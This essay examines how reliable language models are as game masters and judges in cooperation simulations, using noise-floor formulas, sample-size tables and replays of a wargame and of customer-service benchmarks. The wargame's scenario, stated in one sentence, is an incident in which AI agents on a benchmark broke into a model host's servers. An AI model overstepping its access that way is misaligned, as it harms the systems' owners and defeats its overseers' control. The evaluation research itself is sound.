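Take one recorded action with its die roll fixed. Game master 1 passes it with probability $p$ and game master 2 with probability $q$, and each rules independently. They disagree when one passes the action and the other fails it:

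$$d = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

By the same reasoning, game master 1 disagrees with its own repeat with probability $2p(1-p)$, and game master 2 with probability $2q(1-q)$. The mean of these two noise floors is $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. Subtracting it from $d$ leaves

$$d - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = p^2 + q^2 - 2pq = (p-q)^2$$

So the flip rate for a swap should equal the mean of the two noise floors plus the squared gap between the two pass probabilities. If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.6, the game masters disagree 44% of the time. Their floors are 32% and 48%, with a mean of 40%, and the squared gap, $0.2^2$, adds the other 4 points. Two identical game masters would still flip outcomes at their shared floor rate. Epstein uses the mean of the two floors as the threshold for a swap.

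Over many actions, the excess above the bar is the average of $(p-q)^2$. Because the gap is squared, a small excess can reflect a fairly large difference. Epstein found an excess of about 3 points when swapping one frontier model for another, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.17 in pass probability, since $\sqrt{0.03} \approx 0.17$. The two models could differ by 0.17 on every action, or they could agree on 97 actions in 100 and rule in opposite ways on the other three. If a finding depends on a handful of rulings, the second case is much more dangerous when one of those rulings is among the three.

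Telling these apart takes several rulings per action. If each game master rules $K$ times on the same action, the researcher can compare the two shares of passes, $\hat p$ and $\hat q$, and the noise shrinks in proportion:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - \hat q)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{K}$$

With $K = 1$ this is the earlier result. With ten rulings from each game master, a noise term of 14 points falls to 1.4, so a real gap of a few points can be detected.

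The baseline is lower when a model is compared with a fixed rule. A rule always gives the same ruling, so its floor is zero and the mean of the two floors is half the model's floor. Suppose the rule passes an action and the model passes it with probability 0.9. The model then disagrees with the rule 10% of the time and with itself 18% of the time. Comparing 10% with the full 18% would wrongly suggest that the model follows the rule to within its own noise. The correct baseline is 9%, which leaves an excess of 1 point, or $0.1^2$, the square of the difference between the two pass probabilities.

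If both game masters are perfectly repeatable, every pass probability is 0 or 1, both noise floors are zero, and the formula counts every flip as a real difference between them. This includes flips on near-ties, where a 50.1% preference for "welcomed" becomes a certain "welcomed" that a trivial rewording of the prompt might have reversed. Fewer flips therefore do not necessarily mean closer agreement, and a study at temperature zero should still test small changes in wording.

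Drift has the opposite effect. If a hosted model changes from $p$ to $p'$ between the original run and the repeat, the measured floor is too high by $(p-p')^2$. The bar is then also too high, so a real difference between two game masters may look like noise.

Majority voting can lower a noise floor. If a game master passes an action with probability 0.7, two single rulings disagree 42% of the time, but two majorities of 11 rulings disagree only 14% of the time. However, voting also raises the action's success rate from 70% to 92%, which makes outcomes in the simulation nearly predictable. Where luck is meant to be part of the scenario, it makes more sense for the model to judge how hard an action is and for program code to roll the dice, as in Epstein's exercise.

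### Repeat runs of language-model judges

The best-documented repeat tests use language models as judges that read two finished answers and choose the better one. A game master has a different task because it writes an event that every later ruling builds on, rather than picking from a few labels. But a judge's choice resembles a single ruling closely enough to show how unstable such rulings can be.

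Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers, with the two answers in each pair deliberately close in quality, and asked each model 50 times per pair which was better. At temperature 1, the "flip rate", or share of verdicts that differed from the most common one for the pair, averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, with 10 verdicts per pair, it fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

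These figures understate the noise floor as this section defines it. If 20% of verdicts go against the majority, two runs disagree 32% of the time. Applying that conversion to Yagubyan's results for each pair gives a noise floor of at least 18% for both models at temperature 1. But Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the disagreement may reflect a preference for the first answer rather than random sampling.

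Flip rates varied widely from pair to pair, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the 29 pairs, and had a flip rate above 20% on 8 others. The unstable pairs were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning. A game master with a similar pattern would rule almost perfectly consistently on whether Mara has 30 coins, but be about equally likely to rule either way on whether her speech won Tomas over. A single average noise floor for the whole simulation would describe neither ruling, so it is worth measuring the floor separately for the types of ruling a finding depends on.

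Yagubyan also calculated how many verdicts a majority vote needs to match the 50-verdict majority 95% of the time. It needs 11 on average, and more than 50 for the less stable half of the pairs. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but with 20 verdicts per case, some of those changes could be noise on pairs that were close to even.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025, *Rating Roulette*) found less stability with open models. They ran three judges three times each at temperature 0.6 on 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, a standard test in which a judge says which of two chatbots handled a conversation better. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three judges scored 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563. The most stable judge gave the same verdict in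 all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons, so any two of its runs disagreed, on average, on at least roughly 26% of them.

They also tested whether turning off sampling is a good way to reduce this disagreement, using a different task in which judges decide whether a summary is faithful to its source. With sampling off, accuracy against human labels fell for all three judges, but by less than one point, which is no more than the variation between single runs. This is only weak evidence that sampling helps accuracy. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, which is stronger evidence for repeating rulings.

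Norman and colleagues found much higher self-consistency with the same benchmark. They ran 17 judges three to five times at temperature zero, and alpha ranged from 0.888 to 0.992 on MT-Bench and from 0.840 to 0.979 on JudgeBench, a set with objectively correct answers. Temperature probably explains much of the difference from Haldar and Hockenmaier's results, but the models and prompts differed too. Norman and colleagues also suppressed the models' built-in reasoning where they could, which may have removed many of the points at which two runs can diverge. A game master that generates long reasoning before ruling may be less consistent than these judges.

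Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, with an alpha of 0.992, but its verdicts leaned 19 points away from an even split depending on which answer came first. It repeated the same bias nearly every time. A game master with a very low noise floor could similarly favour, in every run, whichever player acts first, and repeating the run would not reveal it.

### How many runs a study needs

The sample size for a claim about cooperation is the number of games, not the number of rulings. A ruling in turn two shapes what the players try in turn five, so forty rulings from one game carry much less information than forty rulings from forty games. Epstein's 378 actions came from nine games, so Epstein calculated the uncertainty by resampling games. If rulings within a game of 42 actions had a correlation of 0.1, the 378 rulings would carry about as much information as 74 independent ones.

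Rerunning the game master on one recorded game, even fifty times, measures only how consistent it is on that game. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar mistake in software testing, where repeatedly scoring the same saved outputs gives closely matching results that reflect the scorer's consistency, not how much the agent varies. To learn whether players cooperate more under one game master than another, the researcher has to let them play again.

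Suppose each run ends in a yes or no, such as whether the strike succeeded, and that the true rate is near 50%. With $n$ runs in each of two arms (two game masters, say, or two agents), the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{n}}$$

With 30 runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 12.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 25 points either way, so a study that finds "no significant difference" between two game masters could easily have missed a difference of 20 points.

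The number of runs needed follows from the same formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm. For a difference of 10 points, that is about 390.

| What the study should detect | Runs per cell | Cells | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-point difference between two arms | 98 | 2 | 196 |
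| 10-point difference between two arms | 392 | 2 | 784 |
| 5-point difference between two arms | 1,568 | 2 | 3,136 |
| 10-point change in the contrast between two agents when the game master changes | 784 | 4 | 3,136 |

The last row applies to most claims about cooperation. A change in the contrast compares two differences, each with its own noise, so detecting it takes twice as many runs per cell and four times as many in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Few researchers would run more than 3,000 simulations to check one comparison between two game masters, so most narrator swaps can rule out only large reversals.

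Several things reduce the number of runs needed. Rates far from 50% vary less, so telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 runs per arm. Graded outcomes are more informative than yes-or-no outcomes. If the outcome is the share of coins that ends up in the defence fund, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, 98 runs per arm are enough to detect a 10-point difference. Using the same dice and starting positions in both arms can also help, because some of the luck cancels out, but the saving shrinks as the two versions of a run diverge.

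Some effects are also large. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, changing the prompt format moved cooperation by 75 points, a difference that was clear with 30 runs per condition.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend far fewer runs, about 9 per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point one. They use the same kind of formula, but each of their runs is an agent's attempt at all 500 bugs, so nine runs are 4,500 attempts, and the agent's average score varies by only about 1.5 points between runs. A researcher who used nine runs in a simulation with one yes-or-no ending per run would have a standard error of about 24 points.

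## Re-ruling recorded actions with a different game master

Epstein's replay, published in October 2026, applies these comparisons to the complete record of the nine games and 378 actions introduced earlier, with every die roll kept. Some of the game masters rule on the record twice. The experiment follows up on Downes-Martin's view that adjudicators are dominant players. If he is right, a new adjudicator should be able to change the results of the same play.

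### The exercise and its dice

The Long Game Project, a wargaming consultancy that Epstein founded, designed the exercise. Its scenario is an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players argue over what anyone can prove about the incident. Each game has seven roles, including the lab, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents, and lasts six turns of one month each, for a total of 42 actions. There are three standards of evidence, which set what the actors will accept as proof of the agents' intentions, and three games use each standard.

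A fixed script supplies the actions. Each action comes with the player's estimate of its chance of success, a list of pros and cons, and its effects if it succeeds. The adjudicator returns a difficulty and a modifier. The program adds the modifier to the roll of a 20-sided die, and the action succeeds if the total reaches the difficulty.

In the original games, a rulebook set both numbers. The difficulty came from the player's stated odds:

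$$\text{difficulty} = \text{round}\left(\frac{100 - \text{stated per cent}}{5}\right) + 1$$

The modifier was the number of pros minus the number of cons, limited to 3 in either direction, plus any adjustment for the player's resources.

In Epstein's example of a flip, a roll of 10 succeeds under the rulebook and fails under Gemini 3.1 Pro. The player claimed a 60% chance, so the rulebook's difficulty was 40/5 + 1 = 9. With the modifier of 2, any roll of 7 or more on the 20-sided die would succeed, a 70% chance. Gemini set a difficulty of 12 with no modifier, which left a 45% chance.

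The two rulings differ by 25 percentage points on how likely the action was to work, and the outcome flipped because the die landed between their thresholds. Any roll from 7 to 11 would have done this, which is five of the 20 faces, or 25%. When both rulings use the same die roll, the chance of a flip equals the gap between their implied chances of success. The results fit this: when Gemini replaced Opus 5 with neither bound by the rulebook, the implied chance moved by 20 points on average and 17.5% of outcomes changed. Dice therefore keep many disagreements between game masters from changing outcomes, a protection missing from simulations that turn every judgement directly into an event.

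### Four ways to rule

Epstein compared four methods named after terms from military wargaming. Under *Rigid* adjudication, the rulebook determines the outcome, as it did in the original games. Under *Semi-Rigid*, a model starts from the rulebook's difficulty, adjusts it if the player's argument justifies a change, moves the modifier within limits, and writes down its reasons. Under *Free*, the model receives the same information about the action but no starting number, and treats the player's stated odds as one more claim. Concordia's game master is closest to Free.

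The last method is a panel, which Epstein calls *Estimative*. Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 each rule separately on the Free prompt, and the median decides. Difficulties alone can overstate how much the models disagree, because their modifiers also differ. On one action, the models gave difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12 with modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6, which implied chances of success of 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%. An early version of the panel took the median difficulty and the median modifier separately, which could pair two numbers that no model had put together. Taking the median of the implied chances instead gave a different difficulty on 307 of the 378 actions, by about 2 points on average.

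The methods differ a lot in how closely the difficulty follows the player's claim. Under the rulebook, the correlation between the two is −1 by construction. Under Semi-Rigid it was −0.93 for Gemini and −0.60 for Opus, and under Free it was −0.31 for Gemini and −0.14 for Opus. The panel's correlation of +0.09 is not quite comparable, because its difficulty already includes the modifier, which the other adjudicators report separately.

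### Noise floors and the swap

Epstein repeated four combinations of model and method on the same actions and dice. These are the shares of outcomes that changed, with 95% intervals from resampling the nine games:

| Game master | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% (1.3 to 4.9) | 15.9% (12.6 to 18.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% (3.7 to 8.5) | 13.5% (10.8 to 16.4) |

Removing the rulebook's number raised Opus's noise floor by 13.0 points and Gemini's by 7.4. Opus's floor was higher under Free in all nine games, while Gemini's was higher in six and tied in three. This is the experiment's best-supported result, though it is partly expected, since a model that starts from a given number has less room to vary.

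Copying the rulebook only partly explains this consistency, though. Under Semi-Rigid, Opus departed from the rulebook's difficulty far more often than Gemini did, yet it was more consistent because it departed in much the same way each time.

Evidence from outside games also suggests that instructions can affect how consistent a judge is. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, running each version of the instructions at least twice at temperature zero. On a rerun, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed when the instructions asked for reasoning before the verdict, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when they asked for the verdict alone. Dropping the request for reasoning and several other instructions also changed the verdicts themselves, raising the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% under the standard criteria.

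The next table compares each kind of swap with its noise floor. When the swap changes the model, the floor is the average of the two models' noise floors. The last two rows show the effect of the extra instructions and tools that an agent session adds to a bare call.

| What changed | Setting | Outcomes changed | Floor | Excess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus for Gemini | Semi-Rigid | 7.7% | 4.4% | +3.3 (+0.5 to +6.1) |
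| Opus for Gemini | Free | 17.5% | 14.7% | +2.8 (−0.5 to +5.9) |
| Semi-Rigid for Free | Opus | 13.8% | 9.4% | +4.4 (+1.6 to +7.3) |
| Semi-Rigid for Free | Gemini | 12.7% | 9.8% | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.5) |
| Agent session for bare call | Opus, Semi-Rigid | 5.0% | 2.9% | +2.1 (−0.9 to +4.8) |
| Agent session for bare call | Opus, Free | 14.6% | 15.9% | −1.3 (−5.8 to +3.4) |

In the Free swap, a new model changed more than one outcome in six, but running the same model again changed nearly as many. That leaves about 3 points for the swap itself, and even that estimate is uncertain. When Epstein left out one game at a time and computed a more cautious interval from the results, the interval included zero under both methods.

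The Opus floors also don't quite match the model swap, because Epstein repeated Opus only inside an agent session, while the swap uses bare calls. Each Opus repeat started twice by mistake, and the two copies saw some of each other's rulings as history, so they are not fully independent. Epstein tried several ways of combining the runs, and the excess stayed between 2.0 and 3.7 points. The bare-call floor is still a guess, and it matters most under Free, where the floor makes up most of the total.

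Yorke found a much larger effect of changing the judge than Epstein did. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts, 19 points more than rerunning GPT-4.1 did. Part of the gap between the studies comes from Yorke's baseline, which counted only GPT-4.1's variation between runs. Including Gemini's would have raised the baseline if Gemini was noisier. Yorke's judges were also older and less evenly matched than Epstein's, and their verdicts decided outcomes directly, with no die roll that could keep a small disagreement from changing the result. A cooperation simulation whose game master rules directly that an alliance has formed resembles Yorke's set-up in this way, so I would not apply Epstein's 3-point effect to it.

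### What the pass rate hides and what it shows

The rulebook passed 271 of the 378 actions. Every other adjudicator changed some of those outcomes, in both directions:

| Adjudicator | Passes | Changed from the rulebook | Failure to success | Success to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 279 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Free, Opus, agent session | 280 | 47 | 28 | 19 |
| Free, Opus, bare call | 287 | 38 | 27 | 11 |
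| Free, Gemini | 251 | 44 | 12 | 32 |
| Semi-Rigid, Opus, agent session | 258 | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| Semi-Rigid, Opus, bare call | 265 | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Semi-Rigid, Gemini | 279 | 18 | 13 | 5 |

The panel's flips largely cancelled out. Nobody knows how many of them were noise, because the panel was run only once. For the four repeated set-ups, the change from the rulebook exceeded the model's own noise by 1.7 to 4.9 points. Flips also largely cancelled out in Yorke's reruns. Between the first two runs of the standard instructions, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, and the overall score moved by about one point.

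Epstein concludes from this that swapping the adjudicator changes who wins but leaves the total about the same. The panel fits that description, but some of the other rows don't. In its agent session, Opus under Semi-Rigid changed 19 outcomes, 16 of them from success to failure. The direct swap under Free is also lopsided. Opus by bare call passed 287 actions and Gemini passed 251, and they disagreed on 66, so Opus must have passed 51 actions that Gemini failed and failed 15 that Gemini passed. The resulting 9.5-point gap in the pass rate is visible in the totals.

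The flip test is weak at detecting this kind of difference. If Opus were 9.5 points more likely than Gemini to pass every action, swapping them would raise the flip rate only 0.9 points above the noise floor by the squared-gap formula in the previous section, because 0.095² is about 0.009. A study of cooperation needs to count both total passes, which show a general lean towards leniency, and flips, which show changes in which actions succeed.

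The lean also depends on the method. These are the average chances of success that each model's rulings implied, all by bare call:

| | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 71.4% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 67.2% |

Without the rulebook's number, Opus ruled more generously and Gemini more strictly. A researcher who tried the swap only under Semi-Rigid would conclude that Gemini is the more lenient game master, while one who tried it only under Free would conclude that Opus is. Averaged over the two methods, the models are only 3 points apart, and averaged over the two models, the methods are about 1 point apart. This is why the interaction between model and method explained more variance than either one alone in Epstein's decomposition. Some of the variance that no factor explained there is the run-to-run noise in the first table.

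### Warning signs that didn't work

The data did not support Epstein's prediction that a panel's ruling is more fragile when its members disagree widely about an action. The panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's on 9.1% of actions where the members' estimates lay within 15 points of one another, 10.9% of those with a medium spread, and 10.5% of those where the spread exceeded 35 points. The correlation between spread and flips in outcome was 0.02.

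That is a fair test of whether disagreement predicts departures from the rulebook, but a poor test of whether it predicts instability, which would need a second run of the panel. The spread also does not account for the die roll. When the members' estimates range from 40% to 80%, a roll of 2 fails and a roll of 19 passes for all of them.

The gap between the result and the threshold is probably a better guide. Yorke measured something similar, the strength of the judge's preference in a separate run. When the judging was repeated without changes, the outcome changed for 43.4% of prompts where the judge had rated the answers as tied and about 5% where it had a strong preference. In Epstein's games, the equivalent is the gap between the modified roll and the difficulty, which any researcher with the logs can calculate.

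Asking the models how sure they were did not help either. Each model on the panel could answer "not sure", an option Epstein took from wargamers' voting methods, and a stated confidence below 0.4 would have counted as an abstention. No model abstained in 1,511 rulings. The lowest confidence was 0.56 and the average was 0.76. Two of the four models, ruling alone on the same Free prompt, changed around one outcome in seven when they ruled again.

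Removing any one of the four models from the panel and recomputing the median changed about 3.8% of outcomes, so no single model dominated the panel. But this check reuses the same rulings, so it doesn't measure how often the whole panel would contradict itself if it ruled on the same actions again.

### From flips to findings

The exercise had published four findings, and Epstein checked which of them would have come out differently. In *access granted*, the lab lets outside investigators examine a phase of the incident that it had kept in-house. This is the closest of the four to a finding about cooperation. In *condition adopted*, the actors agree on a condition for releasing future agents. In *seam named*, the investigators acknowledge that their evidence and the sceptics' share a weakness, because an agent's written reasoning may not show why it acted. In *successor resumed*, the next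 generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work.

Access and condition each happen when a resource, built up by successful actions, crosses a threshold. Seam and successor each depend on one particular action succeeding. Epstein applied each adjudicator's outcomes to the recorded actions, calculated the resources turn by turn, and determined the resulting findings. As a check, the program first had to reproduce every resource value and finding in the original games from the logs alone. The logs did not determine the exact thresholds, so Epstein used 60 and confirmed that anything from 57 to 61 gave the same table.

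Epstein then calculated each finding's *load-bearing count*, the number of rulings it depended on. Each cell below shows how many of the nine games the finding held in. If a set-up was run twice, the arrow points from the first run's result to the second's.

| Adjudicator | Condition adopted (190 rulings) | Access granted (76) | Successor resumed (15) | Seam named (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook, as published | 9 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
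| Panel | 9 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Semi-Rigid, Opus, bare call | 9 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Semi-Rigid, Opus, agent session | 9 → 9 | 2 → 3 | 6 → 7 | 8 → 7 |
| Semi-Rigid, Gemini | 9 → 9 | 3 → 3 | 8 → 6 | 8 → 8 |
| Free, Opus, agent session | 9 → 9 | 3 → 3 | 7 → 6 | 7 → 7 |
| Free, Gemini | 9 → 8 | 3 → 2 | 8 → 7 | 8 → 8 |

Repeat runs weakened the evidence that the successor finding depends on the game master. In the first runs, four of the six replays changed the published count of 6 games, always upwards, and the panel raised it to 9. This suggested that the rulebook might have been too strict on that action. Four replays were then repeated, and all four gave different counts from their first runs, three of them lower. The repeats gave 7, 6, 6 and 7 games. The panel's 9 is the only large departure left, and the panel's replay was not repeated.

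The access finding shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Both Opus replays under Semi-Rigid, one by bare call and one in an agent session, lost the same game, so the loss looked like a property of Opus under that method. But a repeat of the agent-session replay won that game.

A low noise floor did not guarantee stable findings. Opus under Semi-Rigid had the lowest floor in the study, with 2.9% of outcomes changing on a rerun, but three of its 36 game-level findings (four in each of nine games) also changed. Opus under Free had the highest floor, 15.9%, but only one of its 36 findings changed, so which rulings change can matter more than how many. Totals can hide changes in findings as well as in rulings. For Gemini under Free, five game-level findings changed, but the counts in the table moved by only three because two of the changes cancelled out.

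Epstein hypothesizes that a finding with a higher load-bearing count, meaning it rests on more rulings, is less likely to change under a new game master. "Condition adopted" fits this: it rests on 190 rulings, held in all nine games in every first run, and failed once in a repeat run. The pattern doesn't hold consistently across the other findings. "Seam named" rests on the fewest rulings, but it changed less than "successor resumed" and about as much as "access granted", which rests on seven times as many rulings as "seam named".

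Chance is enough to explain that. The Free replays changed about 12% of outcomes, so they should flip one or two of the 15 successor rulings and one or two of the 11 seam rulings. Those numbers are too small to rank the two findings by fragility. The count also doesn't show how close each finding is to being reversed. Access and condition both depend on sums, so they can withstand several flips if the sum is far from its threshold but none if it is just above it. I think the number of flips needed to reverse each finding would be more informative. For seam and successor, one flip could be enough in a given game.

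Large counts protect against scattered flips, which tend to cancel, but much less against flips that mostly favor one side. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that judges can produce very different rankings even with many verdicts. Five models judged 4,000 recorded contests between nine chatbots that people had already voted on. The contests covered 33 pairs of chatbots, so each comparison rested on about 120 verdicts on average. Han and Kim compared each model's ranking of the chatbots with the ranking from the human votes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, so the models at the two extremes must have ranked the chatbots differently. The study did not use dice or a game, but it rejudged fixed material, as a replay does, and had far more of it than Epstein did.

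### How much weight the experiment can bear

Nine games is a small sample, and some action texts recur across seeds. Epstein warns that intervals from nine games are probably too narrow. The table of findings is weaker evidence still. It has 24 cells for the first runs alone, and Epstein did not say in advance which ones mattered or correct for the number of comparisons. All of the evidence comes from one scenario. Epstein plans to repeat the analysis on 735 logged rulings from another exercise in the same series.

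The data don't show which rulings were right. When a game master allows an action that the rulebook failed, it may be correcting the rulebook or making a mistake, and a higher noise floor under Free doesn't mean that Free rulings are worse on average. Repeating the rulings can't settle this. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare running one model many times to weighing a steak on a scale with the butcher's thumb on it, which gives "a very precise but inaccurate answer." They call for calibration against something outside the model. Epstein proposes a small version of this, in which two experienced wargamers would rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings, but has not run it.

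The models may also have changed in the six weeks between the first runs and the repeats, and Epstein recorded no version numbers or temperatures. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Moving to the newer version replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. One new model gave 93% of proposals the same score while still writing a separate, specific justification for each. Those were announced releases, and any change to Gemini's preview version over six weeks was presumably smaller, but no record exists to confirm this.

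Epstein is also testing his own company's engine, and the company could profit if more people adopted wargamers' methods of adjudication. Anthropic's Claude wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper under his direction, and Claude Opus 5 was one of the models tested. It is somewhat reassuring that Epstein discloses all of this and reports a failed prediction, the double launch of the Opus repeats and the weak intervals. The rulings and scripts are available on request, but the exercise engine is not public, so an outsider could check the analysis more easily than rerun the games.

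The most important limit for studying cooperation is that players in any replay cannot react to the new rulings. Live investigators might retaliate, offer a trade or give up if the lab refused them access. The table of findings therefore shows what each adjudicator would have done to the exercise if the players had still acted as recorded.

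## Re-running whole simulations with another model or another prompt

In a full re-run, the players can react to a flipped ruling, which may then lead to a different story or stop having any effect within a turn or two.

### How one ruling spreads through a run

Suppose the game master rules on the first day that Tomas "said he would think about it". Mara may take that as a refusal and spend the second day fortifying her own farm. Tomas sees her looking after herself and does the same, and by the fifth day there is no defence fund. But Mara may also ask again, and if Tomas agrees on the second day, the run ends roughly as it would have without that ruling.

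The structure of the scenario affects which of these is more likely. Suppose a lenient game master passes a cooperative action with probability 0.9 and a strict one with probability 0.8. If an alliance needs five successes in a row, it forms in 59% of runs under the lenient game master ($0.9^5$) and 33% under the strict one ($0.8^5$), so a 10-point gap per ruling becomes a 26-point gap in the outcome. If Mara instead has up to five tries and needs only one success, the alliance forms in more than 99.9% of runs under both, with almost no gap between them. These figures are approximate because real players change their approach after a failure.

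In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ye and colleagues, writing GPT-5.2's persona as a bullet list instead of prose had a larger effect when two copies of the model played each other than when it played fixed strategies. Writing the persona as a table shifted cooperation by 59 points on average against the fixed strategies but by only 1 point between two copies, which cooperated in about 97% or 98% of rounds with either the table or prose.

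The prompt also differed, so feedback between the players may not be the whole reason. In the games against fixed strategies, the prompt described the opponent as following a fixed, unknown policy, and in the live games it described the opponent as another model with the same prompt framing. A player that treats its opponent as its own copy has a reason to cooperate from the first move, before any feedback.

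A second simulation in the same paper has 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation posting on a social network for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues rewrote the agents' profiles from bullet points to prose and measured how strongly agents kept to others who shared their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but the share of decisions aimed at agents from another opinion group rose by about 5 percentage points, and the sorting measure fell by 0.194. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, that share fell by 7 points, a larger change in individual behaviour, but the sorting measure barely changed.

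### Swapping the model that plays the world

A limited search found no study that re-runs a cooperation simulation, in Concordia or anything similar, with only the game master changed. In their conclusion on the Concordia Contest, Smith and colleagues attribute some of the differences in performance to inconsistencies that the underlying language model introduced. One model most likely played the agents, acted as game master and scored the results, so it is unclear in which of those roles the inconsistencies arose.

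The closest evidence comes from tests of customer-service agents in which researchers use language models to simulate the customer and sometimes the shop's computer systems.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, handled 115 retail tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench, such as changing an order or returning a parcel. A task counts as a success if the shop's database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent has passed on all the information the customer needed. Program code checks both, so the scoring did not change with the customer. Each customer model ran through the tasks three times:

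| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The widest gap is 8.9 points. With three runs on each side, its 95% interval is about 1 to 17 points, and it is the largest of six possible gaps, so the true effect could be much smaller. Seshadri and colleagues also warn that Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, may have seen the benchmark during training. Chance could account for most of the difference among the other three customers.

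GPT-4o gave the most consistent results when it also played the customer, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest that a closer match between agent and user may make evaluations more stable. Three runs are too few to establish this. Even if it is true, it would be a poor reason to use one model for everything in a cooperation simulation, because the stability could come from shared tendencies.

They then had people play the customers in 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. GPT-4o succeeded in 45.2% of the tasks with US participants, close to its 50% average with simulated customers, which the choice of tasks guaranteed. The gaps were larger at some difficulty levels. On tasks where GPT-4o had failed all five tries with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five tries, it succeeded only 39.0% of the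 time with people. Part of the first gap comes from sorting tasks by only five tries, because a task with a true success rate of 15% still fails five times in a row 44% of the time. Sorting explains much less of the second gap.

*Lost in Simulation* used only one agent, so it can show that the choice of customer model affects the agent's level of success, but not whether that choice would change which of two agents looks better.

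Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, did compare several agents, and their set-up is closer to a game master. They work at the payments company PayPal and wanted to test agents without building a working copy of its systems. Language models play the customer, decide the result of each operation the agent attempts, and keep a running record of the accounts. Another model judges at the end whether the customer's goal was met. Apart from playing the customer, these are the game master's jobs of ruling, informing and scoring.

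They tested five agents on 51 scenarios, ten times each, under three configurations. The default used one OpenAI model for every role. The first alternative used GPT-5 for the simulated world and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, and the second used Gemini 2.5 Pro for both. These are the percentages of goals completed:

| Agent | Default | GPT-5 world, Gemini judge | Gemini world, Gemini judge | Change from second to third |
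|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 | +10.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 | +8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 65.8 | 70.6 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 53.8 | 64.6 | +10.8 |

The last column comes closest to a narrator swap with live players, because both configurations use the same judge and differ only in the simulated world. The match is imperfect because the customer changed along with the rest of the world. The swap raised every agent's score, by 8.2 points on average.

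The five agents finish in the same order under all three configurations. In the breakdown described earlier, differences between agents account for 73% of the variation among the 15 scores, the configuration for 24%, and the interaction between the two for 3%. Each score comes from 510 runs, so chance alone gives an error of about 2 points, roughly the size of the interaction. Changing the configuration therefore shifted the overall level of the scores a lot but had little effect on the differences between agents.

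The gaps between models varied more across configurations than their ranking did. The fine-tuned Qwen model led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.3 points in the default configuration and by 9.4 when Gemini ran the simulated world. Fine-tuning added 11.7, 18.1 or 15.4 points to the small Qwen model, depending on the configuration. These results support the claim that fine-tuning helps, but not that it adds a fixed 12 points.

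These results also show no sign that agents do better in a world simulated by a model from their own family. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the model simulating the world, the Gemini agent gained the least of the five agents and the GPT-5 agent gained as much as any.

Chuang and colleagues also found a small example of one component's errors spreading to another. When they replaced the model that tracks the accounts with the weaker GPT-4o, the share of runs in which the simulated systems invented information rose from 1.3% to 3.6%. Those systems read their answers from the tracked record, so a mistake in the record becomes a false answer to the agent. The simulated systems also invented more information as the researchers removed more facts from the written scenario.

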